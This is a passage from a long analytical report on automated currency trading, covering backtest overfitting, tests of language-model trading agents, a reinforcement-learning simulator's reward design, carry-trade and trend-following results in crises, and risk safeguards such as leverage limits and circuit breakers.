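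Another measure shows whether choosing the best variant helps at all. *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting* (2014), by Bailey, Borwein, López de Prado and Zhu, defines that probability as the chance that the variant with the best result in one part of the data ranks below the median of all variants in the rest. To estimate it, the owner records the profits of every variant over time and cuts the history into, say, 16 blocks. There are 12,870 ways to pick eight of them. For each choice, the owner finds the best variant on those eight blocks and checks its rank on the other eight. The estimate is the share of cases in which that variant ranks below the median.

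In one of the paper's examples, the share was 74%. The winners had Sharpe ratios between 1 and 3 on the blocks used to choose them, but 78% of them lost money on the other blocks. For a real investment strategy, the share was about 4%, and about 3% of the winners lost money on the other blocks.

The paper explains why the more common precaution, setting aside one stretch of data for a final test, is weaker. Researchers usually know what happened in that stretch, the result depends heavily on which stretch they choose, and the method ignores how many variants they tried. But the block method can also miss losses from jumps because it compares variants with one another. If all of them buy euros at the franc floor and go bankrupt together, the ranking may still look stable. The separate figure for losses covers that case, provided that the jump is in the data.

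### How backtested strategies did on later data

The largest comparison of backtests with later results comes from Quantopian, a company whose website let amateurs write and test share-trading programs. *All that Glitters Is Not Gold* (Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues, 2016) tested 888 of these programs on at least six months of prices from after their development. The backtest Sharpe ratio explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later results, a correlation of under 0.16. The more often a user had backtested a program, the larger the gap between its backtest and later results, as the theory predicts.

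Some of the weakness comes from noise in the later results. A Sharpe ratio measured over six months has a standard error of about 1.4. If the programs' true Sharpe ratios had a standard deviation of 0.5, knowing each one exactly would explain only 11% of the variation in the measured ratios. The backtests explained less than a quarter of that.

Volatility and the largest drawdown carried over better than the Sharpe ratio. This fits the previous section's point that a program can learn the size of moves but hardly their direction. A machine-learning model that combined many features of the backtests explained 17%.

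Some more recent trading programs let a language model make the decisions. Published tests of them often covered less than a year and fewer than ten stocks. Li, Kim and colleagues began by repeating one such test, in which FinMem's developers had reported a 62% gain on Tesla shares between October 2022 and April 2023, with a Sharpe ratio of 2.68. The repeat test gained 20% with GPT-4o-mini and 5% with GPT-4o.

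They then built FINSABER, a test framework that covers 2004 to 2024 and more than 100 stocks, including companies that were later delisted. The table shows average Sharpe ratios for FinMem, a second program named FinAgent, and buying and holding.

| | 91 shares picked at random | Rising years | Falling years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy and hold | 0.32 | 0.61 | −0.28 |
| FinAgent | 0.09 | 0.12 | −0.38 |
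| FinMem | −0.25 | −0.19 | −0.97 |

Both programs took too little risk when shares rose and too much when they fell. A simple statistical forecast from past returns had a positive Sharpe ratio in every kind of year. The models' training data may also have covered these decades, which should have helped them.

The "falling years" column rests on 2008 alone. The study counts a year as falling if the S&P 500 lost at least 20%, and no other year in the period did (2022 just missed). The models tested are also far weaker than those of late 2026. The result is better evidence that the earlier tests were too short and too selective than that language models can't trade. The study covers shares traded without leverage, and with leverage, taking the same risks in a falling market would lead to a margin close-out.

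### A simulator built to be realistic

Saidd's reinforcement-learning environment for EUR/USD is designed to avoid several of these errors. The program never trades at the price it based its decision on, and the environment scales inputs using only the training data. One check places a marker value in a future bar to confirm that it never appears in the program's inputs.

The simulated account starts with $100,000 and can hold positions of up to 30 times its equity. The simulator charges each trade the spread, a round-trip commission of $3.50 per lot and 0.5 pips of slippage, and it charges or credits overnight interest on open positions. It closes all positions if equity falls below half of the initial margin or a quarter of the starting capital.

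That makes it much better than a simulator without a broker, but it still misses some of the effect of jumps. It always sets slippage at half a pip, while the client in the franc example had 2,650 pips, and it checks the margin only at the end of each hour.

The sterling crash of October 2016, which is not in Saidd's data, shows what an hourly check would miss. A program that was long pounds at 15 times leverage would have been closed out after a 5% fall, losing at least 75% of its account. At the low on the Reuters platform, the loss would have been 132% of the account. About ten minutes later, the pound had settled 2.2% below its starting level. If the pound stayed there until one o'clock, the simulator would record a 33% loss and leave the position open.

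### What the agent learns from a very large loss

After each hour the simulator adds up eleven reward terms, each multiplied by a fixed weight.

| Term | Weight | Counts |
|---|---|---|
| Profit after costs | 1.00 | change in equity over the hour |
| Holding bonus | 0.03 | keeping a profitable position |
| Volatility | 0.01 | unstable equity |
| Drawdown | 0.05 | new losses from the account's peak |
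| Transaction costs | 0.10 | spread, slippage, commission, interest |
| Overtrading | 0.02 | frequent trades |
| Adding to winners | 0.05 | each further addition |
| Adding to losers | 0.12 | each further addition |
| Margin use | 0.05 | using much of the margin |
| Forced liquidation | 2.00 | a forced closing |
| Invalid action | 0.10 | an action the account doesn't allow |

The simulator then clips the sum to the range −1 to 1. Clipping keeps a single extreme hour from disrupting learning, but it also gives a very bad hour and a catastrophic one the same value. The next table expresses the profit term as a fraction of equity, sets the liquidation term to −1 when it applies, and ignores the small terms.

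| What happens in the hour | Profit term | Clipped reward without the liquidation term | Clipped reward with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of 0.5% | −0.005 | −0.005 | −0.005 |
| Loss of 60%, forced liquidation | −0.6 | −0.6 | −1 |
| Loss of 290%, forced liquidation | −2.9 | −1 | −1 |

The liquidation term restores part of the training signal about large losses. It gives every forced closing the maximum penalty, whereas losing 60% of the account in one would otherwise bring a penalty of only 0.6. But because the reward is clipped after the penalty is applied, the agent still receives the same reward whether a forced closing loses most of the account or leaves it owing almost twice the account's value.

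This can teach an agent to take far too much leverage. Suppose a position in a pegged currency earns 0.02% a day for each unit of leverage, and the peg breaks once in 870 days with a 29% jump.

| Leverage | True average result per day | Average clipped reward per day, as a percentage of equity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.013% | −0.013% |
| 10 | −0.13% | +0.09% |
| 30 | −0.40% | +0.49% |

The trade loses money at any leverage, and loses more at higher leverage. But once leverage is high enough for the jump to wipe out the account, raising it further increases the daily income without lowering the clipped reward for the jump. The agent therefore learns to use the maximum. If the simulator applied the liquidation penalty after clipping, the jump would reduce the reward by 3 instead of 1, which would deter the agent from using a leverage of 10 but not 30. A much lower reward floor or a hard limit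 on position size would be more reliable.

All of this assumes that the training data contain a price jump. Saidd's agent trained on data from 2022 to 2024, when EUR/USD made no move like the franc's in 2015.

### A Sharpe ratio of 0.765 on the training data

With all eleven terms, the agent had a Sharpe ratio of 0.765 and a total return of 57%. Each result in the paper comes from the data the agent trained on and from a single random start. Saidd had held-out data from 2025, with 5,000 hourly bars for each currency pair, but did not use it. Saidd states these limitations and makes no claim about future profits.

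The agent went through the 20,000 training hours about 50 times, and its network has at least roughly 400,000 weights, which is ample capacity to memorise the hours in which the price rose. The paper compares seven versions of the reward, with Sharpe ratios from 0.237 to 0.765. The best of seven programs with no skill would be expected to reach about 0.8 over three years, so picking the best version would be enough to explain its Sharpe ratio.

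The figures are also inconsistent. Saidd gives the agent an annual return of 14.8% and an annual volatility of 4.1%, a ratio of about 3.6. If the ratio was 0.765, volatility was about 19%, and a program that volatile could hardly have had the reported largest drawdown of 2.3% over three years. The same check gives consistent figures for the four simple benchmark strategies, so the problem seems to lie in the figures for the learning agents. In a separate experiment, what appears to be the same design returned 13% instead of 57%.

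### A test that would count

A useful test starts with walk-forward periods. The owner fits the program and picks its settings on, say, 2010 to 2014, freezes everything, and tests it on 2015, then moves the window forward a year and repeats. The owner reports each year separately, along with the number of variants tried, because changing the program after seeing the results and rerunning the test turns the test years into training data.

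*Equity Strategy Backtesting* (2026) holds back several blocks of data at a time for testing. With ten blocks and two held back, there are 45 splits, which combine into nine complete test histories instead of one. But most of those splits train on data from after the test period, so they can't show how a program would have performed in its first crisis.

Even a long price history has few jumps, so the owner should add some to the simulation. That means picking an hour, shifting all later prices by 3%, 9% or 29% against the program's position, and continuing the simulation. Repeating this at random hours gives the average loss, and picking the hour with the largest position gives the worst. The price should skip the levels in between, so that no order can fill there. For the first few minutes after the jump, the spread should be 100 to 300 pips instead of 2, and the simulator should check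 the margin at every new price. Regulators already expect professional trading firms to stress-test their algorithms.

The report should then give the loss at the stop level next to the loss at the worst fill. For the franc client, the loss is 1,000 francs at the stop and 35,000 francs at the lowest genuine price on EBS. Barclays at first filled some orders at even worse prices.

No test can establish how often such jumps will happen, but dividing the loss from a jump by the yearly profit gives the number of years between jumps at which the program breaks even. A program that earns 12% a year with a leverage of 5 loses 45% in a 9% jump against it, so it needs at least 3.75 years between such jumps to break even. For a 29% jump, the same calculation gives about 12 years, but the program could not recover because it would lose 145% of the account.

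## How automated currency strategies fared in financial crises

A financial crisis can hurt some automated currency programs and benefit others, depending on the positions they hold when it begins and how they manage those positions as prices move. In the autumn of 2008, a program that held Australian dollars bought with borrowed yen lost heavily, while one that followed trends could profit from the Australian dollar's fall against the yen.

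### Carry trades before 2008

Every month or quarter, a carry program ranks currencies by interest rate, buys those with the highest rates and sells those with the lowest, without using a forecast. It profits from the difference in interest as long as the high-interest currencies don't fall by as much.

Brunnermeier, Nagel and Pedersen (2008), in *Carry Trades and Currency Crashes*, measured what carry trades earned and how they failed, using eight currencies against the US dollar from 1986 to 2006. Their main measure is skewness, which is negative when the largest moves tend to be losses. The high-interest Australian dollar tended to crash, with an average skewness of −0.32 in its daily changes, while the low-interest yen tended to jump, with an average of +0.32. Differences in interest rates account for 81% of the variation in skewness among the eight currencies.

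The table shows the quarterly results of portfolios that buy the one, two or three currencies with the highest interest rates and sell the same number with the lowest.

| Currencies bought and sold | Average return per quarter | Standard deviation | Skewness | Annual Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 2.2% | 6.8% | −0.70 | 0.65 |
| 2 and 2 | 1.6% | 5.1% | −0.75 | 0.64 |
| 3 and 3 | 1.8% | 4.5% | −0.98 | 0.78 |

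US shares had a Sharpe ratio of 0.41 and a skewness of −0.88 over the same years. Adding currencies reduced the portfolio's volatility but not its skewness, because high-interest currencies tend to crash together.

Brunnermeier and colleagues attribute the crashes to forced selling by leveraged traders, which triggers more forced selling, as in a price cascade. Gains don't force anyone to buy, so the same doesn't happen when prices rise. Two results support this explanation. When the interest gap was wider by one percentage point a quarter, skewness in the next quarter was about 0.24 lower. Skewness was also about 0.33 lower in the quarter after a 10% gain, which fits the idea that gains attract more traders, who later have to sell.

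Other economists think that high-interest countries are more exposed to rare disasters, and that investors earn a premium for bearing this risk. The yen's jump in October 1998 favours the forced-selling explanation, since no major economic news accompanied it. The two explanations are compatible, and a program cannot distinguish between them from the average return.

### August 2007 to February 2009

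Currency strategies began losing money more than a year before Lehman Brothers failed. Melvin and Taylor (2009) describe these losses from the viewpoint of practitioners at a large fund manager in *The Crisis in the Foreign Exchange Market*. Investors who had lost money on American mortgages, and then on shares, cut their other risky positions. On 16 August 2007 the Australian dollar fell 7.7% against the yen, compared with an average daily change of 0.7% that year. If the interest gap was 6 percentage points a year, the fall equalled more than 15 months of interest. A trader holding Australian dollars against yen at 10 times leverage would have lost 77% of the account.

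Carry trades recovered within weeks, and investors rebuilt their positions. Between 7 and 12 November the Australian dollar fell another 9% against the yen.

Hedge funds trade through a prime broker, a bank that lends to them and guarantees their trades. The broker may demand cash or close positions when a fund's value or monthly return falls below a set level. This is the hedge fund equivalent of a margin close-out, and Melvin and Taylor report repeated cases in November 2007. Funds held similar positions, so one fund's forced sale caused losses at the others.

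The worst losses came after Lehman's bankruptcy on 15 September 2008. Melvin and Shand (2016), in *When Carry Goes Bad*, simulated a portfolio that bought three high-interest currencies of developed countries and sold three low-interest ones. Scaled to a volatility of 10% a year, it lost 32% between late July 2007 and early February 2009. That is more than four years of profit at the average rate Brunnermeier and colleagues measured for 1986 to 2006. A trader who held three times the position without reducing it would have lost nearly everything.

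The same strategy in emerging-market currencies lost 16% in 36 days. The Brazilian real fell by 34% against the dollar and the South African rand by 35%. The portfolio was short the Korean won, one of its low-interest currencies, and the won's 19% fall reduced the loss.

When an automated carry strategy has lost 1.5%, it is hard to predict whether the losses will end soon or continue. Melvin and Shand counted 54 carry losses of at least that size in developed currencies since 1983, lasting from one day to 689. High financial stress at the start was associated with longer losses in developed currencies but shorter ones in emerging markets. They found this difference puzzling and suspected that it came from the different sample periods.

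In a simulation, a currency carry strategy did better when it left the market during periods of high stress. Melvin and Taylor built a stress index from bank shares, credit spreads, volatility and similar data for 17 countries. They then compared holding Deutsche Bank's carry index throughout 2000 to 2008 with leaving it whenever stress was unusually high. Holding it throughout returned −1% in total because the crisis wiped out the earlier profits, while leaving during stress returned 38%. The gain would be smaller in practice because the simulation ignores trading costs. Leaving a month late also reduced the strategy's return per unit of risk from 0.69 to 0.42 over the whole period, and to zero for 2005 to 2008.

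Trading costs were high just when carry programs needed to sell. A bank that had quoted a 4-pip spread on dollar-Swiss franc trades of $50 million or more now quoted about 16 pips.

Jorda and Taylor (2012) point out in *The carry trade and fundamentals* that the research on these losses mostly concerns naive carry trades based only on interest rates. Programs that also accounted for whether a currency was overvalued may have done better.

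### The yen unwinding of August 2024

In the summer of 2024 the yen was again the main currency that carry traders borrowed. In *The market turbulence and carry trade unwind of August 2024*, Aquilina, Lombardi and colleagues (2024) put yen-funded carry trades at roughly 40 trillion yen ($250 billion) and think the true figure was higher. The yen stopped falling in early July. The Bank of Japan then raised its interest rate, and on 2 August a US jobs report disappointed investors. On 5 August Japan's TOPIX share index fell 12%. The yen and the Swiss franc rose, and the Mexican peso, the Brazilian real and the South African rand fell.

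None of the triggers was dramatic, but volatility had been low for a long time, which had encouraged traders to borrow. When it rose, they had to find more margin or sell. The exchange-rate moves were not large by the standard of earlier carry crashes, and markets calmed down within the week. Aquilina and colleagues don't estimate how much carry traders lost, but they note that only part of the trades had been closed and that some traders were already rebuilding theirs.

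The yen's rise in 2026 repeated parts of this pattern. A yen-funded dollar position held from the dollar's July peak to its September low lost about 7%, before interest. By early November, speculators' net bets against the yen had fallen to an eighth of their June peak, according to Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds slash yen shorts as currency volatility hits four-year low*. Fewer such bets leave less to unwind, but carry positions have tended to build up in similarly calm markets.

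### Why the speed of a crisis matters to trend followers

A trend-following program buys what has been rising and sells what has been falling, so its position grows as a move continues. A simple version shows when this pays. Let X be the percentage change in the rate since the start, and suppose that the program's position each day is k times X. Its total profit after T days is then exactly

profit = (k/2) × [X_T² − sum of the squared daily moves]

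The first term is the gain from the rate's overall move, and the second is the loss from its daily ups and downs. A program that bets on reversals holds the opposite position and gets the same result with the sign changed. The table ignores trading costs and assumes that k is 0.2, so a 5% fall leads to a position equal to the whole account.

| What the rate does | Trend follower | Reversal program |
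|---|---|---|
| Falls 0.5% a day for 20 days | +9.5% | −9.5% |
| Falls 10% in one day, from a standing start | 0% | 0% |
| Falls 0.5% a day for 10 days, then regains it all in one day | −2.75% | +2.75% |
| Moves 0.5% up and down in turn for 20 days | −0.5% | +0.5% |

The trend follower earns almost 10% from a 10% fall if it has time to build a position, and nothing otherwise. In the third row, the program is fully short when the price jumps, so it loses 5%, more than it had earned during the fall.

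The euro in 2008 resembles the first row. It traded at about $1.59 until late July and fell to about $1.25 by the end of October. If its daily moves averaged around 1.2%, the formula gives the trend follower a profit of about 36% and the reversal program a loss of the same size. Real programs limit their positions and use smoother signals, so these figures don't estimate what any of them earned.

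### The trend-following record

The published records mostly cover funds that trade futures on shares, bonds and commodities as well as currencies. Many of these funds are commodity trading advisers, or CTAs, and most CTAs use computer programs to follow price trends. Société Générale's SG Trend Index tracks some of the largest CTAs.

| Period | Index | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, part of the year | SG Trend | up more than 26% |
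| 2024 | Barclay Currency Traders | +11.1% |
| May 2024 to May 2025 | SG Trend | −20.4% |
| 2025, to August | Barclay Currency Traders | −1.7% |
| 2026, to October | SG Trend | +14.4% |

*Index performance analysis gives strategy perspective* summarises data from EDHEC, a French business school, in which 2008 was the worst year for every hedge fund strategy covered except CTAs and short sellers. That alone doesn't show that CTAs made a profit.

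The Barclay index in the table covers managers who trade currency futures and forwards, whether by computer or not. According to Lambert (2025), in *Currency Traders End Year on Strong Note*, it has gained every year since 2006 except 2017, including 2008, 2020 and 2022. No annual gain reached 10% between 2003 and 2024, but the average manager's small profit in 2008 was far better than a carry portfolio's return. However, hedge funds that used Lehman as their prime broker, even profitable ones, faced a wait of years for their cash, if they got it at all.

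The March 2020 crisis was much faster, with the pandemic hitting markets within weeks. The Barclay BTOP50, another index of futures funds, has had no drawdown larger than 9.7% since January 2020 (Aussie Turtles, *Battle of the Trend Following Indexes*, 2026). It therefore can't have lost more than that in the pandemic, but we can't tell from this figure whether these funds made money in March 2020.

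In 2022 inflation and interest rates rose for most of the year, and trends in bonds and the dollar lasted for months. These conditions suited trend followers better than almost any before. But *Trend following’s bumper returns mask fading convexity* reported at the time that research by the investment firm Versor had found the strategy no longer reliably gains when shares crash. Good returns in a year of slow trends are little evidence of how the strategy would perform in a sudden fall.

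Trend-following strategies gained in 2022 but lost money in the reversals of 2024 and 2025. Cambridge Associates' *Does Trend-Following’s Recent Struggle Signal That the Strategy Is Structurally Broken?* ranks the 20.4% drawdown as the index's second largest since it began in 2000. A fund that loses 20.4% needs a 25.6% gain to recover.

Much of the damage came in early April 2025, after President Trump announced broad tariffs. Markets fell sharply and then recovered quickly. The SG Trend Index's loss for the month grew from 0.34% to 6.43% within a week, according to Top Traders Unplugged's *Trend Following* (2025). By the end of May, the funds run by Systematica, Transtrend and Aspect Capital had lost an estimated 18.5%, 16.3% and 15% for the year, according to Hedgeweek's *Macro hedge funds outpace trend followers amid market volatility* (2025).

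Currency managers fared better. Lambert (2025), in *Currency Traders Struggle Amidst CTA Rebound*, reports that they lost only 1.7% in the year to August. The previous year, which included the yen unwinding, had been their best since 1997. Aquilina and colleagues think many momentum funds had bet against the yen, then switched sides when it turned in July. If so, the slow turn gave them three weeks to change position before the violent moves of early August, and their yen purchases made those moves worse for carry traders.

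The SG Trend Index gained 22.8% in the two years to October 2026, including 18.2% in the last twelve months. It therefore returned only about 4% in the first year, which included both the April 2025 losses and a strong recovery. An owner who switched the program off in May 2025 would have taken the losses and missed the recovery.

Avdeenko's view that automated speculation does best in very volatile markets is only partly right for trend followers, because they need large moves that last. The large moves in April 2025 did not last.

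### Programs that bet on reversals

The last row of the table shows how a reversal program typically performs. It earns half a percent every 20 days while the rate moves back and forth, and then one steady 20-day trend erases the gains from 19 of those periods. Grid and martingale programs are extreme versions of this strategy because they add to the position far faster than k = 0.2 and close it at the first small profit.

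Such a program benefits from a fast crisis that reverses, provided that it is still in the market when prices turn. Someone who bought American shares at the close on 5 August 2024 had a profit by the end of that week. But Japan's main clearing house raised the deposit on long positions in share index futures by 60% to 80% during the episode. Suppose a currency broker similarly raised the margin rate on an account with a leverage of 20 by 70%, from 3.33% to 5.67%. By the close-out formula, the account could then survive an adverse move of only 2.2%, down from 3.3%. The program could lose its position before the reversal even if the price fell no further.

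The evidence on how these programs did is thin, because the Barclay and SG indices don't report them separately. The nearest well-documented group is the Japanese private traders described earlier, some of whom ended up in debt after the yen's jump of January 2019. In shares, Melvin and Taylor recall that supposedly market-neutral portfolios suffered huge losses in July 2007, in moves that people described as five standard deviations or more. Many of those funds buy shares that have fallen behind similar ones and wait for the gap to close, which is the same bet these programs make. The funds were also large, professional and diversified, so there is little reason to expect a private trader's program in a few currency pairs to do better.

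### Execution algorithms

Execution algorithms are agency algorithms that split a customer's order, such as selling $50 million for francs, into small pieces to avoid moving the price. A customer can instead ask a bank for a price on the whole amount. The bank then bears the risk that the rate moves while it unwinds the position, and charges for this through the spread. A customer who uses an algorithm saves most of the spread but bears that risk.

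Both sides of this choice get worse in a crisis. If a customer sells evenly over an hour, the standard deviation of the average price, compared with the price at the start, is about

daily standard deviation × √(1/24) × √(1/3)

The table uses Melvin and Taylor's spreads for the dollar against the franc, with an assumed rate of 1.15 and assumed daily moves of 0.7% in normal times and 2% in a crisis.

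| | Cost of trading with the bank (half the spread) | Price risk of selling over an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Normal market | 2 pips | 9 pips |
| Crisis | 8 pips | 27 pips |

A company that has to pay a bill may prefer to switch the algorithm off and accept a certain loss of 8 pips. A fund that trades every day can let good and bad hours average out, so it has more reason than before to keep the algorithm running, because the saving has quadrupled while the risk has tripled. Volatility and spreads rose together in March 2020, as they had in 2008, so customers faced the same trade-off and could reasonably make opposite choices.

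Some algorithms also perform badly in a crisis because of how they are designed. One that waits for others to accept its price may sell almost nothing while the market falls, then have to sell the rest at a much lower price. One that aims for a fixed share of trading speeds up when activity rises. After Lehman's failure, the number of EUR/USD trades on the electronic platforms was 92% higher than before the crisis, but the dollar value of trading had fallen because banks were passing unwanted positions to one another in small pieces. An algorithm that measured activity by the number of trades would have sold faster even though the market had become thinner.

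### What the records leave out

Performance data overstate results because vendors advertise the programs that survive and nobody publishes the accounts of those that fail. Suppose 100 retail programs each earn 10% a year, but every year a tenth of those still running lose everything in a price jump. After five years, 59 are left, each up 61%, but the average for all 100 is a loss of about 5%.

Professional indices have a milder form of the problem, since managers report their results voluntarily and some report late or stop. *CTAs End 2025 on a Positive Note* (Lambert, 2026) gave the Barclay CTA Index's gain for December 2025 as 1.25% when 85% of the funds had reported. If the remaining 15% had lost 10% on average, an equally weighted index of all the funds would have lost 0.4%. Most late reporters have probably not failed, but a fund in trouble has the least reason to report quickly. Index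 providers also revise their figures. In October 2026 one trend index showed a loss of 1.3% for the month, while its year-to-date figures implied a loss of 1.7%.

Academic studies of carry trades avoid this bias because they simulate a fixed rule on all currencies. But they assume that the trader could hold positions to the end, which forced closing prevents during crises.

There are also very few crises to learn from. Carry trades have had two well-known major unwindings since 2007, and one lasted about a hundred times as long as the other. The record is even thinner for the reinforcement-learning and neural-network systems described earlier. Some of their backtests include a crisis, but there are no published results from live trading in one. Their owners don't yet know whether such a system behaves more like a carry trader, a trend follower or a reversal program when prices jump, and its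 behavior may change each time it is retrained.

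## Safeguards and what they achieve in an abrupt move

The owner of a learned trading system can't tell in advance how it will behave when prices jump, so the limits placed on it matter a lot. Most safeguards act during the move by closing positions or halting trading, and many of them need a working market to do so. Position size is different because the owner sets it before the move.

### Sizing the position for the jump

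An owner who accepts losing a share f of the account in a jump of size J has to keep

leverage ≤ f / J

The table applies this to three jumps from earlier sections.

| Loss the owner accepts | 3% (yen, January 2019) | 9% (pound, October 2016) | 29% (franc, January 2015) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the account | 6.7 | 2.2 | 0.7 |
| 50% | 16.7 | 5.6 | 1.7 |
| 100% | 33 | 11 | 3.4 |

The leverage limit in the bottom row only prevents debt. At a leverage of 3.4, the franc's jump leaves 1.4% of the account. The limit also depends on the account's currency. If a client keeps euros and borrows francs, the loan grows by 41% in euros, so the limit is 2.4 instead of 3.4. A fill at 0.5696, the lowest quote of that morning, would have lowered the 3.4 limit to 1.9.

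Limiting leverage can greatly reduce profits in normal times. At a leverage of 3.4, the $5,000 account that held one lot of euros can hold only about 0.14 of a lot, so a program that would have made $500 a month makes about $70.

The cost is much smaller for a program that already sets its positions by volatility. In the earlier example with a daily risk budget of 1%, a cap of 1.7 times equity doesn't affect the ordinary currency, held at 1.4 times, but cuts the calm pegged one from 10 times to 1.7. An owner can calculate both the volatility-based limit and the cap, and use the smaller. That limit has to cover all positions that would lose together, such as the bets on the dollar that Avdeenko's program held on 20 September 2011.

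Avoiding debt is a low standard for a program that should grow over many years. Let g be its yearly gain per unit of leverage between jumps, and T the average number of years between jumps against it. Ignoring ordinary ups and downs, the account grows fastest at

leverage = 1/J − 1/(g × T)

A program that earns 12% a year at a leverage of 5 has a return per unit of leverage, g, of 2.4%. If a 29% jump hits it once in 20 years, the best leverage is about 1.4, and if once in 50 years, about 2.6. If such jumps come more often than once in 12 years, the break-even interval calculated earlier, the program shouldn't trade at all. Ordinary volatility lowers the best leverage further, and nobody knows the actual interval between jumps, T.

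### Paying someone else to carry the gap

A guaranteed stop is a stop-loss that the broker promises to fill at exactly the set level. It triggers like any other stop, but the broker bears any slippage and charges a fee for this. A fair fee for the gap risk is the probability of a jump times the slippage it would cause.

IG filled the franc client's stop at 0.9250 instead of 1.1900, which on a position of 100,000 euros meant slippage of 26,500 francs. If such a jump comes once in 870 trading days, a fair charge for guaranteeing the stop is about 30 francs a day. The position earns only 24 francs a day at an income of 0.02% a day, the figure in the earlier example of a pegged currency. On these figures, the trade would lose money on average with or without the guarantee.

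A broker that guarantees a stop can't sell at the stop level during a jump either, so it has to pay for the gap itself. It can also withdraw the guarantee for the currency where traders most need it, as IG had done with the franc. The guarantee also depends on the broker staying solvent. IG lost nearly $50 million on the franc and called its finances "extremely robust", according to Fortune, but Alpari UK did not survive. Negative balance protection works like a guaranteed stop at the point where the account is empty, so it also depends on the broker's solvency.

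The owner can also buy a put option, the right to sell euros at a fixed rate (the strike) until a set date. The owner doesn't need to find a buyer for the euros during the jump, because the option's seller owes the difference between the strike and the new rate. The table gives rough prices for options lasting 20 trading days, for an account with a leverage of 10, assuming a bell curve with daily moves of 0.7%.

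| Strike | Price, share of the position | Price, share of the account | Largest possible loss, share of the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% below the current rate | 0.5% | 5% | 25% |
| 5% below | 0.07% | 0.7% | 51% |

Traded options with distant strikes cost more than this, since sellers know that large moves are more frequent than a bell curve predicts. At 5% a month, the nearer strike would use up the profit of almost any program. The distant strike is cheap but still allows a loss of half the account.

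An option held at a different firm doesn't count towards the margin at the broker, so the broker may still close the trader's euro position at a bad price. If the rate then recovers before the trader sells the option, the loss remains but most of the option's gain, which would have offset it, is gone.

### Why a loss limit needs its stated price

A loss limit stops the whole program once its losses reach a set amount. In *Evolving ab initio trading strategies in heterogeneous environments*, Dewhurst, Li and colleagues (2019) applied three limits to neural networks that had learned to trade in simulated markets. The program halts if profit falls a set amount below its peak, if profit falls by that amount in a single step, or if the position reaches 150 contracts.

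They argue that a loss limit can give a program without any edge a positive average profit. If π is the final profit and ℓ the limit, then

average of max(−ℓ, π) ≥ average of π = 0

Both this and the earlier result that exit levels can't create a gain in a market without drift are correct, because they describe different limits. The formula replaces only final outcomes worse than −ℓ. A real limit closes the position the first time the loss reaches ℓ, even if the loss would later have shrunk.

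Suppose the program's monthly profit has a standard deviation of $1,000, and the limit is also $1,000. The limit in the formula raises the average profit from zero to $83. A real limit triggers in 32% of months if the rate follows a random walk, and in half of those the program would have ended the month above −$1,000. On average, the recoveries it misses equal the further losses it avoids, so the average profit stays at zero. The $83 is the fair price of an option that pays out any loss beyond $1,000, and the limit that Dewhurst and colleagues call "perfect" gives the program this option for free.

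A real limit can still be worthwhile because it removes the largest losses, but only if the program can close the position at the limit. With a leverage of 10 and a limit of 5% of the account, the limit triggers after an adverse move of 0.5%. If the rate instead jumps 3% against the position, the account loses 30%, and if it jumps 9%, the account loses 90%. The owner then takes a large loss despite the limit, after missing recoveries in ordinary months because the limit closed positions early.

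The backtest by Dewhurst and colleagues makes the limit look close to perfect because it uses ten-second average prices for EUR/USD and GBP/USD and charges no trading costs. Halting is therefore free in the test even when the real spread is 100 pips. The test period, 2016 to mid-2019, includes the pound's crash of October 2016, but the published averages don't show what happened that night. The researchers credit the limits with severely reducing the networks' losses, but all the networks they compared had the limits, so the size of the effect is unknown.

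### FXCM's circuit breakers

A circuit breaker halts trading on a platform when prices move too far or too fast. Euromoney's *Circuit breakers* reports that FXCM's breakers stopped new quotes and trades within ten seconds of the Swiss National Bank's announcement. But in FXCM's own timeline, printed with the article, the halt came at 9:30:57, which is 57 seconds after the announcement and 13 seconds after the rate broke through 1.20 on EBS.

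The breakers did protect clients from some absurd prices. At 9:35:16, one of FXCM's suppliers sent bids of 1.1078, 0.5696 and 0.9769 within two seconds. On 100,000 euros, the best and worst of these differ by almost 54,000 francs. Drew Niv of FXCM told Euromoney that most clients exited above 1.02 because of the firm's protection against off-market prices.

Trading resumed at 10:23, when liquidity was as low as 5% of normal. The clients' positions and FXCM's matching positions with banks stayed open during the 52-minute halt. A halt stops new trades, but the loss on an existing position keeps changing with the market.

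The $300 million that FXCM then had to borrow from Leucadia was expensive. The joint statement *Leucadia National Corporation And FXCM Announce $300 Million Financing* (Mondo Visione, 2015) gives a two-year term and an initial interest rate of 10%, and Leucadia got a share of the proceeds if FXCM sold itself or its subsidiaries. Finance Magnates reported that the rate would rise by 1.5% each quarter. If that means percentage points, the first year's interest on the full amount would be about $37 million. FXCM later raised its estimate of the loss from $225 million to $276 million.

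Whether a program should close or freeze its positions depends on what the price does next. The table shows the loss for an account with 3x leverage.

| Event | Closed early | Closed at the low | Frozen until the market settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pound, October 2016 | 3% at $1.2494, before spreads widened | 26% | 7% |
| Franc, January 2015 | 8% at 1.17, in the first minute | 87% | 43% at 1.03 |

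Closing early was best in both cases, but only programs whose orders arrived before the bids disappeared could do it. Freezing was far better than selling at the low, but the franc trader still lost 43% because most of that move was permanent.

Niv wanted circuit breakers on every currency platform, so that trading could pause across the whole market while a new rate formed. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange already had two kinds for currency futures. One pauses trading briefly so that traders can post more quotes, and the other stops it for longer and reopens with wider price limits. Both triggered on the day of the franc's jump. But a pause on one venue doesn't stop trading on the others. In October 2016 the Chicago exchange paused trading for ten seconds, and the pound kept falling elsewhere.

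Glenn Stevens, chief executive of the broker GAIN Capital, argued that circuit breakers suit exchanges, whose market makers must both buy and sell, and that banks have no such duty in currencies. David Collins of SuperDerivatives, a financial technology firm, asked who would police a global halt. Niv himself accepted that a global halt would need an international agreement. A broker's halt therefore protects clients from bad quotes on its own platform, but it can't restore the bids the broker needs to close positions.

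### Layers around a learning program

An owner can also separate the part of a program that learns from the part that limits risk. *An Automated FX Trading System Using Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Dempster and Leemans, 2004) describes a EUR/USD system with three layers. A small neural network uses recent price changes to output a long or short signal. A risk layer determines whether the system acts on that signal. The top layer regularly retunes both according to how much risk the owner accepts.

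The risk layer has four rules:

- It ignores proposals whose signal is weaker than a threshold.
- Every trade has a trailing stop.
- After a stop triggers, the system waits a set number of minutes, on the assumption that a market that has just surprised the model will keep doing so.
- If total profit falls too far below its peak, the system shuts down and issues a warning.

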